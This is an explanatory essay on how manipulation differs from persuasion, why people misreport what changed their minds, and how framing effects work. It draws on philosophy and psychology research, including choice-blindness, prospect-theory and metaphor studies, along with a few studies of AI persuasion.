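# How Framing and Other Cognitive Biases Shape Beliefs Unnoticed, and How to Tell Manipulation from Persuasion

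## Persuasion, manipulation and the ways an influence can go unnoticed

People influence one another's beliefs and decisions by argument, by threats, and by means in between, such as flattery, guilt, choice of wording or leaving out a fact. Manipulation usually means the objectionable part of that middle range. Philosophers have tried to define it, and psychologists have studied how it can work, often through cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgment from a standard such as logic or probability theory. Both fields have to account for people often being unable to say afterwards what changed their minds.

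The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with an example. Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. His reasons have failed to persuade her, and he is unwilling to force her. The entry lists ten other tactics he could use. For example, he could exaggerate the advantages of X, make Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y (a guilt trip), or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting). He could also let her know that he will sulk or end the friendship if she does Y (emotional blackmail).

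Irving first tried rational persuasion. He offered reasons and evidence that Tonya could examine and reject, and she rejected them. Coercion, which he has ruled out, would make the consequences of refusing so bad that nobody could reasonably expect her to refuse. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable, though its exact definition is disputed. Deception means deliberately giving someone a false belief, as Irving would if he told Tonya that X pays twice what it really pays. Much manipulation is deceptive, but Irving could also manipulate Tonya by sulking openly, which gives her no false belief.

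Manipulation has no sharp boundary with persuasion or coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, described a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course and could still refuse, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. They counted this as manipulation because the doctor neither persuaded the patient nor made refusal impossible.

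A nudge is milder still. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used the term for subtle, non-coercive changes in how a choice is presented, intended to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level. A surgeon who favours an operation tells the patient that 90% of people survive it, and does not say that 10% die. Some defenders of nudges argue that these cannot be manipulation, because something has to go at eye level and the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers on a crowded subway car are bound to bump into each other, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival job candidate out of the door. This reply rebuts only the argument from inevitability, so someone may still think the cafeteria manager blameless for a different reason.

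### What counts as manipulation, and when it is wrong

Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, an FBI interrogator, has to find it. If he guilt-trips her into revealing where it is, he has manipulated her in the ordinary sense, but few people would want him to refrain. So we can call an act manipulative without blaming the person who did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates an identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?).

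Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. One moderate view is that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. On that view, Irving is right on balance to use manipulation when a bomb is about to go off, but he should still prefer an honest method if he has one. Another view is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but the presumption can lapse altogether, so that Irving has no reason even to look for a more honest method. Sport seems to fit this second view better, since a footballer who feints owes the defender no apology. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. But Cohen also counts as manipulation much of what most people would call tact, such as using non-rational means to calm someone's insecurities at a social occasion.

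The question of what counts as manipulation is closely tied to the question of whether it is wrong. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and then condemns all manipulation, condemns nearly every way people influence each other except argument. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes a split among theorists over where to begin. Some think a good definition must explain the disapproval the word carries, while others want a purely descriptive term and a separate moral argument. This disagreement carries over to the main rival definitions, which are based on concealment, bad reasons or pressure.

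Manipulation can still be objectionable when it leaves the target better off. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away because Irving manipulates her. She is better off, but it would have been preferable for him to help her honestly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of AI systems, distinguishes process harm, which lies in the way an influence works on a person, from outcome harm, which lies in the resulting belief or act. Irving's manipulation does process harm but no outcome harm.

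### Beliefs, choices and the size of an effect

Irving can get Tonya to do X with or without changing her beliefs. Exaggeration works by changing what she believes, but if he nags her, she may give in while still thinking that another plan, Y, is better. Noggle borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which one man uses both kinds of influence. Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him away. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic has to take him. Half an hour later he returns with a police escort, who now believe that he is a danger to himself. The admitting officer, who heard the plan in advance, need not believe anything new about Smith's health, because Smith has left no workable alternative to admitting him.

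The distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because many of the famous ones record choices rather than beliefs. A patient who accepts an operation after hearing the survival rate may believe the odds are the same as a patient who declines after hearing the mortality rate.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes and actions in the same experiments. Across two studies, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model argued for a real petition with some participants and chatted about a neutral topic with the rest. In the second study, the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations.

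Most of this research reports its results in percentage points or standard deviations. Percentage points compare shares of people. If 30 in 100 sign in one group and 50 in 100 in the other, the effect is 20 percentage points. This is different from the percentage increase, which is 67%. A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely people's answers usually spread around the average. If the SD on a seven-point scale is 1.5 and a message raises the average answer by 0.3 points, the effect is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2 SD. Researchers often write this ratio as *d*. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A shift of 0.15 SD moves a person from the middle of a bell-shaped spread to about the 56th percentile.

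The SD of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5, or 50 percentage points, so the effect of 19.7 percentage points on signing was at least 0.39 SD. That is at least roughly two and a half times the effect on support. Some studies ask for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the change in "percentage points", which is easy to misread. A rise of ten in these studies means that the average answer moved by ten points, not that ten people in a hundred changed sides.

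Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. They found no sign of this, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. This is weak evidence because there were so few conditions; by a standard calculation, the true correlation in the first study could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. More tellingly, supplying information on the issue raised support the most of the eight strategies but produced the fewest signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points against 23.7 for the strategy that produced the most. Attitudes also shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did.

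A persuader who is good at changing minds can also be good at prompting action. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and found that AI's advantage in changing attitudes extended to real donations. But without checking, we can't assume that a finding about choices also holds for beliefs, or the reverse.

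### Three ways of not noticing

A person can miss an influence because the cue never reaches awareness, as when a word flashes on a screen for a few hundredths of a second. A person can also notice the cue but not its effect. The surgeon's patient heard "90% survive" and may sincerely deny that the phrasing mattered. Or a person may notice the effect but not the purpose behind it. Othello knows that Iago's reports are making him jealous, but he takes Iago for a friend and does not know that Iago means to ruin him.

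The distinction between an unseen cue and an unseen effect goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of how well people report on their own thinking. The review also lists a third possibility, that people are sometimes unaware of their own response. This makes matters worse, because someone who does not realise that their opinion has changed has no reason to ask what changed it. Hidden purposes are not on the list because they require someone who is trying to influence you, and the review covers stimuli of every sort, whether or not anyone put them there deliberately.

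Which of these a rule covers makes a practical difference. The European Union's AI Act bars certain AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness". A narrow definition of these techniques covers only stimuli that people do not perceive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) favours a broader one, which also covers cases where the person is likely to miss how the influence works or how it affects their decisions and beliefs. The narrow definition would leave out nearly everything a skilled persuader does, but the broad one would probably cover a large part of ordinary advertising without the Act's other conditions, such as significant harm.

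When someone uses framing, repetition, one-sided selection of facts or praise, the target hears every word but misses the effect, the purpose or both. Some manipulation is entirely open. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parent can see both the method and the aim, and a parent who gives in knows why.

### Subliminal messages and their reputation

The popular picture of hidden influence is still a cue that people don't consciously see, and it owes a lot to James Vicary, an American market researcher. In 1957 he told the press that flashing "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen had raised popcorn sales by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. As Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015) recount in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, Vicary later admitted to making up the data. Belief in subliminal influence persisted after his admission, and they cite a figure that 62% of American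 adults think subliminal messages assault them continuously.

Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, pooled 23 results from nine articles that tested whether subliminal advertising changes what people choose. The average effect was 0.0045 SD, which is effectively zero. Two results, both from the same article, were strongly negative. Without them the average rose to 0.12 SD, about the difference between 47 people in 100 choosing a product and 53 in 100. Trappey called the influence negligible. Six extra customers in a hundred could matter to an advertiser, but that figure depends on discarding the two most unfavourable results after seeing them. Ten of the 23 results also came from a single article, so they provide less evidence than 23 independent results would.

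In *Mechanisms of Masked Priming*, Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet pooled laboratory studies in which a second image covers the first before people can notice it, and found that the hidden material influenced their responses. In consumer studies, positive results tend to depend on people's existing needs or traits. Flashing a brand name for iced tea made people more inclined to order it if they were already thirsty. Bustin and colleagues flashed either "Red Bull" or a scramble of the same letters for 33 milliseconds to 140 people online, then asked how likely they would be to order the drink if they had to stay up late. The average ratings on a seven-point scale were 3.41 for the brand name and 2.57 for the scramble, a gap of nearly 0.4 SD, but people low in sensation seeking showed no effect. This was one small study of stated intentions, with no strict test that the words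 were invisible, so it is weak evidence compared with the pooled results. At most, the research suggests that a flashed word can make people more inclined to choose something they already partly want.

Claims that visible cues influence people unnoticed have also often failed to replicate. Social priming is the idea that incidental exposure to a word or theme changes how people later behave without their knowing it. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications. The average effect was 0.40 SD in the 18 that included an original author and 0.002 SD in the 52 by independent teams, none of which found a significant effect in the original direction. Such claims are hard to check by asking participants, because the theory predicts that they will report no influence. Telling an unnoticed effect from an absent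 one requires comparing people who met the cue with people who did not, and having researchers with no stake in the result repeat the comparison.

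## Why people misreport what changed their minds

People readily give reasons for their opinions, but they are often wrong about the cause. According to Nisbett and Wilson, a cue such as the order of the options shifts a person's judgment, and the person doesn't remember the shift. When asked for a reason, the person offers a plausible one and sincerely mistakes it for a memory. A stranger could have guessed the same reason, because it is one that usually explains such a judgment.

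Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence comes from a study they ran in a shop as a consumer survey. They laid four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

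The review describes a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman that shows how completely people can lose track of a change in their own opinions. High-school students gave their opinions on 30 issues, including busing children to schools in other areas for racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth student, whom the researchers had primed to argue the other side. Most of those who had favoured busing ended up against it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. On average, the former supporters remembered having been opposed. A comparison group recalled their answers accurately, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. No student reported that the discussion had changed their position.

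To find out where the reasons come from, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

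The readers reported very accurately what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she was and 0.11 for how flexible. The outsiders were about as accurate as the readers on every quality, and their guesses correlated between 0.77 and 0.99 with the readers' reports. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups were relying on the same common beliefs about causes. Most people think a good academic record suggests intelligence, but few suppose that they will like someone more if they expect to meet her. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a strict test of awareness, in which a person counts as aware of an influence only if they can report it more accurately than an outsider can guess it.

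People also name causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the passage's impact.

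### Objections to the early evidence

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of their studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that the readers had access to what had influenced them. They thought researchers should stop asking whether people have such access and study when they have it.

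The original analysis was also fragile, because each correlation compares group averages across only five facts. The correlation of −0.31 for liking is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.8. Averages can also hide individuals who knew what had influenced them. The stocking study has the same weakness, since someone who picked the left-most pair may have been right to deny that position had influenced her, and so may some of those who picked the right-most. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

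In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that researchers often infer unawareness from weak tests. They wanted tests to ask about whatever actually drove the choice, immediately afterwards and under conditions that help people remember. On their account, the stocking survey asked about the wrong thing. Shoppers probably compared the pairs one after another, and people who do this with similar items tend to favour the last. If so, position mattered only because it set the order in which shoppers looked at the pairs, which affected how good each pair seemed. A shopper who said she chose the pair that seemed best would have been correctly reporting her immediate reason.

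*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking study, draws a similar distinction between a decision process and the causes that act on it. It argues that sceptics about introspection show that people misjudge the causes, then wrongly conclude that people cannot observe the process. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does not help someone worried about manipulation. The stockings were identical, so any difference in quality that shoppers perceived came from the arrangement. A shopkeeper who knew this could sell more of whichever pair he put on the right, and his customers would think they had chosen it for its knit.

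### Choice blindness

The stocking study shows that position mattered across the group but cannot show that any particular shopper was mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by using a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of these rounds, he secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

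Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something, the figure was at most 26%. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces participants had actually chosen. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others mentioned a feature of the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice "choice blindness". Psychologists call the sincere but false explanations confabulation.

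How many swaps people notice depends partly on how thoroughly researchers check. Johansson and colleagues asked participants increasingly pointed questions afterwards, then explained the trick and let them pick out the photographs they suspected. If they had stopped after the first question, they would have counted only one of the late detections. They accepted that asking in every round whether the photograph was the right one would probably have caught more swaps, and that most people would have spotted them if told to watch for them. They argued that ordinary conversation involves no such tests. That seems right if we take the result to measure what people notice when they have no reason to be suspicious. The same issue arises in research on whether people notice the influence of a metaphor, an arbitrary number or a slanted chatbot.

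This result also doesn't prove Nisbett and Wilson's claim. People who justify a choice they never made must construct at least part of the justification afterwards, but they don't necessarily invent the reasons for their real choices too. Still, the participants had no obvious way to tell the two kinds of justification apart, and the raters found almost no difference between them.

### Defending opinions one never gave

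Few people have much at stake in a choice between photographs of strangers, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden strip of paper then came away from the questionnaire, exposing new wording that reversed two of the statements by changing "permitted" to "forbidden" or vice versa. The ratings stayed the same, so each person now appeared to hold the opposite view on those two issues.

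Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said, as judged by three raters who did not know the original answers. People with stronger opinions noticed more of the reversals, but even those who had chosen 1 or 9 missed nearly a third. Reluctance to contradict the experimenter probably doesn't explain much of this, because people could say they had misread the question, and many did.

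*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such reversals last. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants rated political proposals from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read their answers back, while the other half also explained them. Participants could change any of these answers by pressing a button beside it.

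People accepted about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same proposals again a few minutes later, their new ratings were on the opposite side from their original ones for 73% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 67% in the second. A week later, the figures were 41% and 47%, compared with 12% and 17% for answers the software had not altered.

These figures probably overstate the effect, because people had already been less confident in the opinions they failed to correct, and such opinions may drift anyway. Since the software chose at random which answers to alter, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including those that people corrected, with all the unaltered ones. On that comparison, the false feedback changed opinions modestly, without anyone offering the participants an argument. Opinions moved by 12 or 13 points within minutes and by about 5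 to 7 points a week later.

The participants supplied the arguments themselves, which seems to have mattered. Across both experiments, people who accepted an altered answer and explained it moved about 30 points towards it, compared with about 20 for those who only read it back. A week later, the shifts were roughly 20 and 10 points. Explaining an answer also made people somewhat more likely to correct it, by about ten percentage points in each experiment. When all altered answers are counted, including corrected ones, the difference between explaining and reading back was therefore small and could have been chance. Giving reasons may help people notice a false answer, but strengthen its effect if they miss it.

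People may accept an altered answer partly because they trust the written record over their memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping, answered questions about it and then discussed their answers, some of which the researchers had secretly changed. When they answered again, they often moved towards the false versions, and they changed the unaltered answers much less often.

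Choice blindness only sometimes changes what people later prefer or do. Strandberg and colleagues note that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that swapping photographs of faces changed people's preferences at first but not a week later. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered voters' answers on campaign issues before Sweden's 2010 election. The voters detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some shifted their voting intentions.

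Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the test before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and reproduced only part of this result. The 56 people they interviewed in the street missed 60% of the altered answers, and a much larger online group missed 55%. The researchers then told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. Nobody interviewed in the street changed their voting intention. Online, 5% did, against 3.9% in a comparison group whose answers were not altered, a difference small enough to be chance. Evidently, strong feelings about a candidate can persist even after people are given a false report of their own views on the issues.

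The online participants were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they didn't ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues took this as a sign that people had unconsciously detected the alterations. But the software had moved the answers close to the middle of the scale, and people may simply feel less sure of moderate answers.

### The bias blind spot

People who accept that this happens tend to think it happens to others. In the original photograph study, 84% of the participants who noticed no swaps thought they would have noticed if someone had tried this on them.

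The same holds for bias in general. In three surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar or fellow travellers at an airport. Students at a selective university might really be less biased than the average American, but the members of a class can't all be less biased than the class average. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective, even after reading how the tendency to see oneself as better than average could have affected them. In another study, participants called a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result biased, but saw no bias in their own equally self-serving one.

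Pronin (2007) traces the blind spot partly to where people look for evidence of bias. We judge whether other people are biased by what they do, but we judge ourselves by searching our thoughts for a wish to favour one side. Bias usually works without such a wish, so we find none and conclude that we are being fair. People also tend to assume that they see things as they are, and so conclude that anyone who disagrees is biased. But introspection may not be the whole explanation. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) compares it with two others: that people who claim to be less biased really are, and that the effect comes from how people interpret the survey questions.

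### When people do know

People often misidentify what changed their minds, but they sometimes get it right, and Nisbett and Wilson did not claim otherwise. They expected people to be right when the real cause is plausible and easy to recall, and few other plausible causes compete with it. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits you, you will dislike him and know why. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists also have some idea of how much weight they give to different facts. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training in the rules of the job rather than to introspection. Even if that is correct, someone who infers the right cause still knows what it was.

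They also predicted that people would tend to overlook the order of the options and contrasts with whatever came just before, because neither looks like a reason for liking or believing something. People would also tend to overlook their surroundings and things that did not happen, because these rarely come to mind when someone asks for a reason. The researchers expected delay to make matters worse, since people forget what influenced them and fall back on stock explanations. A persuader can often control these influences. The patient who heard the survival rate from her surgeon may be right that it persuaded her, but from memory alone she cannot tell whether the death rate would have put her off.

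## How framing changes judgments

Researchers can test whether framing changes a decision by giving one group of people the survival rate and another the death rate, a comparison that a single patient can't make. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and colleagues did this in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982). They asked clinic patients, doctors and graduate students to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery had the higher five-year survival rate, but 10 in 100 patients died during the operation or soon after it, while nobody died during radiation treatment. Some participants read how many people survived each stage, and others read how many died. When the materials named the treatments, 18% chose radiation after reading the survival figures and 44% after reading the mortality figures, and the shift was at least as large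 among doctors as among patients.

This is a framing effect, a change in judgment or choice caused by how the same facts are described. The two groups had the same information, since anyone who knows that 90 people in 100 survive an operation can work out that 10 die. Amos Tversky, who also worked on the cancer study, and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed the most influential explanation of why the groups still chose differently.

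### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. A group of 152 students chose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most (72%) chose A, the sure option.

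Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Under Programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. C and D have the same consequences as A and B, respectively, but only 22% of this group chose the sure option, C.

Both choices are defensible, because each programme saves 200 people on average and people differ in their willingness to gamble. Letting the wording determine the choice is harder to defend. Each student saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, the gap of 50 percentage points means at least half of the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

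Their explanation, prospect theory, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording can set. When the students read about lives saved, the reference point was 600 deaths, so every survivor was a gain. When they read about deaths, it was nobody dying, so every death was a loss. People also become less sensitive to further changes as outcomes move away from the reference point. The difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and winning $120, and the same goes for losses. A loss also usually hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

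Tversky and Kahneman (1992) put numbers on this. They wrote the subjective value *v* of an outcome *x* as:

- *v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 if *x* is a gain
- *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 if *x* is a loss

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra unit count for a little less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. We apply the formula to the disease problem by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability.

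| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | Sure option |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418 | Gamble |

The preference reverses because of the exponent. On this formula, saving 200 people is about 38% as good as saving 600, so it beats a one-third chance of saving all 600. Likewise, 400 deaths feel about 70% as bad as 600, which is worse than a two-thirds chance of losing all 600. The factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the deaths version equally, so on this calculation the reversal doesn't depend on losses weighing more than gains, although people often explain the disease problem that way.

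The calculation shows the direction of the effect but cannot predict its size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the numbers from 25 graduate students' choices between money gambles, and people may not value lives the way those students valued dollars. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities. With the 1992 estimates, a two-thirds chance of a loss counts as only about 0.56, which makes the gamble look even better in the deaths version. A one-third chance of a gain hardly changes.

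The same formula helps explain the cancer study, where the factor of 2.25 does matter. In the mortality version, choosing radiation avoids 10 immediate deaths in 100, and a loss of 10 has a value of about −17. In the survival version, radiation raises the number of immediate survivors from 90 to 100, which increases the value by only about 5. So the main advantage of radiation feels more than three times as large to people who read about deaths.

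Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who have a definite preference are "normally unaware of alternative frames" and of how another frame might change their minds, but would want their preferences not to depend on the frame. Someone who sees both frames, and prefers A to B in one and D to C in the other, knows that they have to give up one preference, but nothing in the problem shows which.

### Kinds of frame

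In the disease problem, the two descriptions are logically the same. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, the political scientist James Druckman (2001) calls such descriptions equivalency frames and contrasts them with emphasis frames, which stress some considerations over others, so that the information itself differs. "95% employment" and "5% unemployment" are equivalency frames. A politician who describes spending on the poor as a way to help people get ahead and an opponent who describes it as a tax rise are using emphasis frames, because each raises a consideration that the other leaves out.

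Some cases are hard to classify. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans said they would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% said they would "forbid" it. Most people would probably agree that the two are equivalent. Still, "forbid" sounds harsher, and some respondents may reasonably have thought the interviewer was asking about a more drastic policy.

Researchers usually divide positive and negative equivalency frames into three types, based on what the speaker describes. Risky-choice framing describes options that carry different amounts of risk, as in the disease problem. Attribute framing describes one feature of a single thing. For example, people rate minced beef as less greasy and better in quality when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Goal framing describes the consequences of doing or not doing what the speaker recommends.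 For example, a health leaflet can say that using sunscreen will lower your risk of cancer, or that going without it will raise your risk.

An emphasis frame can work by changing how much weight people give to things they already care about. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which students read a news report about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally at their university. Those who read a version about free speech were more tolerant of the rally than those who read a version about public safety. The second group also rated public order as more important, which accounted for their lower tolerance. The researchers also tested whether the reports had simply brought certain words to mind, but students who had read about free speech were no quicker to recognise words such as "liberty".

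A student who becomes less tolerant of a rally after reading about safety has not necessarily made a mistake, because the risk of violence is a good reason to worry. Critics usually object that an emphasis frame leaves out the other side. With an equivalency frame, the listener can work out the other description from the one given, but seldom does.

### How large the effects are

The size of a framing effect depends heavily on the kind of frame. The original disease problem produced an effect of about 1.2 SD, by a standard conversion. Later studies have confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller. The Many Labs project (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an average effect of about 0.6 SD. The table below gives the averages from the meta-analyses that Flusberg and colleagues collect, with those reported as correlations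 converted to SDs.

| Kind of frame | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Risky choice | 0.44 and 0.52 SD in two meta-analyses |
| Attribute | 0.26 SD in one meta-analysis; about 0.5 SD for attitudes and 0.4 SD for behaviour in another |
| Goal, studies from 1997 to 2003 | 0.44 SD |
| Goal, health messages about detecting disease | 0.08 SD in favour of stressing losses |
| Goal, health messages about preventing disease | 0.06 SD in favour of stressing gains |
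| Metaphor compared with literal wording | 0.14 and 0.18 SD in two meta-analyses; 0.11 SD for political topics |

Even the larger figures are probably too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. One meta-analysis of positive and negative frames in moral problems found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for this bias.

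Many health campaigns have relied on the idea that people respond more to losses than to gains. In 1987, Beth Meyerowitz and Shelly Chaiken gave college women a leaflet about breast self-examination. Some read that women who examine themselves have a better chance of finding a tumour early, and others read that women who don't examine themselves have a worse chance. The second group intended to examine themselves more, and four months later they reported having done so. But when Daniel O'Keefe and colleagues pooled many studies, they found that stressing losses was only about 0.12 SD more effective at encouraging people to get checked for breast cancer. It made no measurable difference for skin cancer or dental checks.

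Stressing gains works slightly better on average than stressing losses for encouraging prevention, but the difference varies widely by topic. The advantage was about 0.3 SD for dental hygiene and 0.35 SD for exercise to prevent obesity, but there was none for healthy eating or skin cancer prevention. People promoting sunscreen therefore have little reason to prefer either version. This is consistent with the disease problem, where people make a single choice on paper with almost nothing but the wording to guide them. Whether someone wears sunscreen next summer depends on many other things, such as the weather, the price and their habits.

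Findings that very small changes of wording produce large changes in behaviour have a poor record of replication. Just before the 2008 American presidential election, researchers gave registered voters in California a short survey. One version asked how important it was "to be a voter" and the other how important it was "to vote". Turnout was 95.5% among people who read the noun and 81.8% among those who read the verb. The researchers suggested that the noun appealed to people's wish to see themselves as voters. Alan Gerber and colleagues have since failed to reproduce the effect on turnout, in papers from 2016, 2018 and 2023. Defenders of the original study reply that field experiments are difficult to repeat exactly. That is true, but a campaign that wanted to use the effect would face the same difficulty.

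### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether a metaphor can change people's views on policy without their knowing. They gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. There were two versions with identical crime figures. One described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the other as a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The researchers then asked the students what Addison should do.

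Among students who gave a usable answer, 74% of those who had read about crime described as a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about it described as a virus. The others proposed social reforms, such as improving schools or reducing poverty. This pattern matched the suggestions of a separate group asked about real beasts and viruses, who wanted to hunt down and cage a beast, but to trace the source of a virus and protect people from it.

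A second experiment changed only one word, calling crime either "a beast" or "a virus" in the first sentence, and the gap was about the same (71% and 54%). Merely thinking about the word wasn't enough, because when participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, their proposals did not differ. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. It affected which aspect of the problem people chose to look into further when it appeared in the first sentence, but not when it appeared in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that people use an early metaphor to interpret what follows.

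When the researchers asked the students to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 15 of the 485 (3%) chose the metaphor, and nearly all the others chose the crime figures. In two later experiments, 7% and 15% named the metaphor. Leaving out the people who named the metaphor did not change the results.

This is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks. The researchers asked for the most influential part, and a student who underlined the murder figures may have been right that they mattered most, while also suspecting that the word "beast" had some effect. In their follow-up paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the two researchers also raised the possibility that people knew the metaphor had influenced them but didn't want to choose it. So in the new experiments they asked participants to fill in the missing word in the first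 sentence. Few could remember it, and the result was the same whether or not they could. That counts against the idea that people were hiding what they knew, although someone can notice a word while reading and forget it a minute later.

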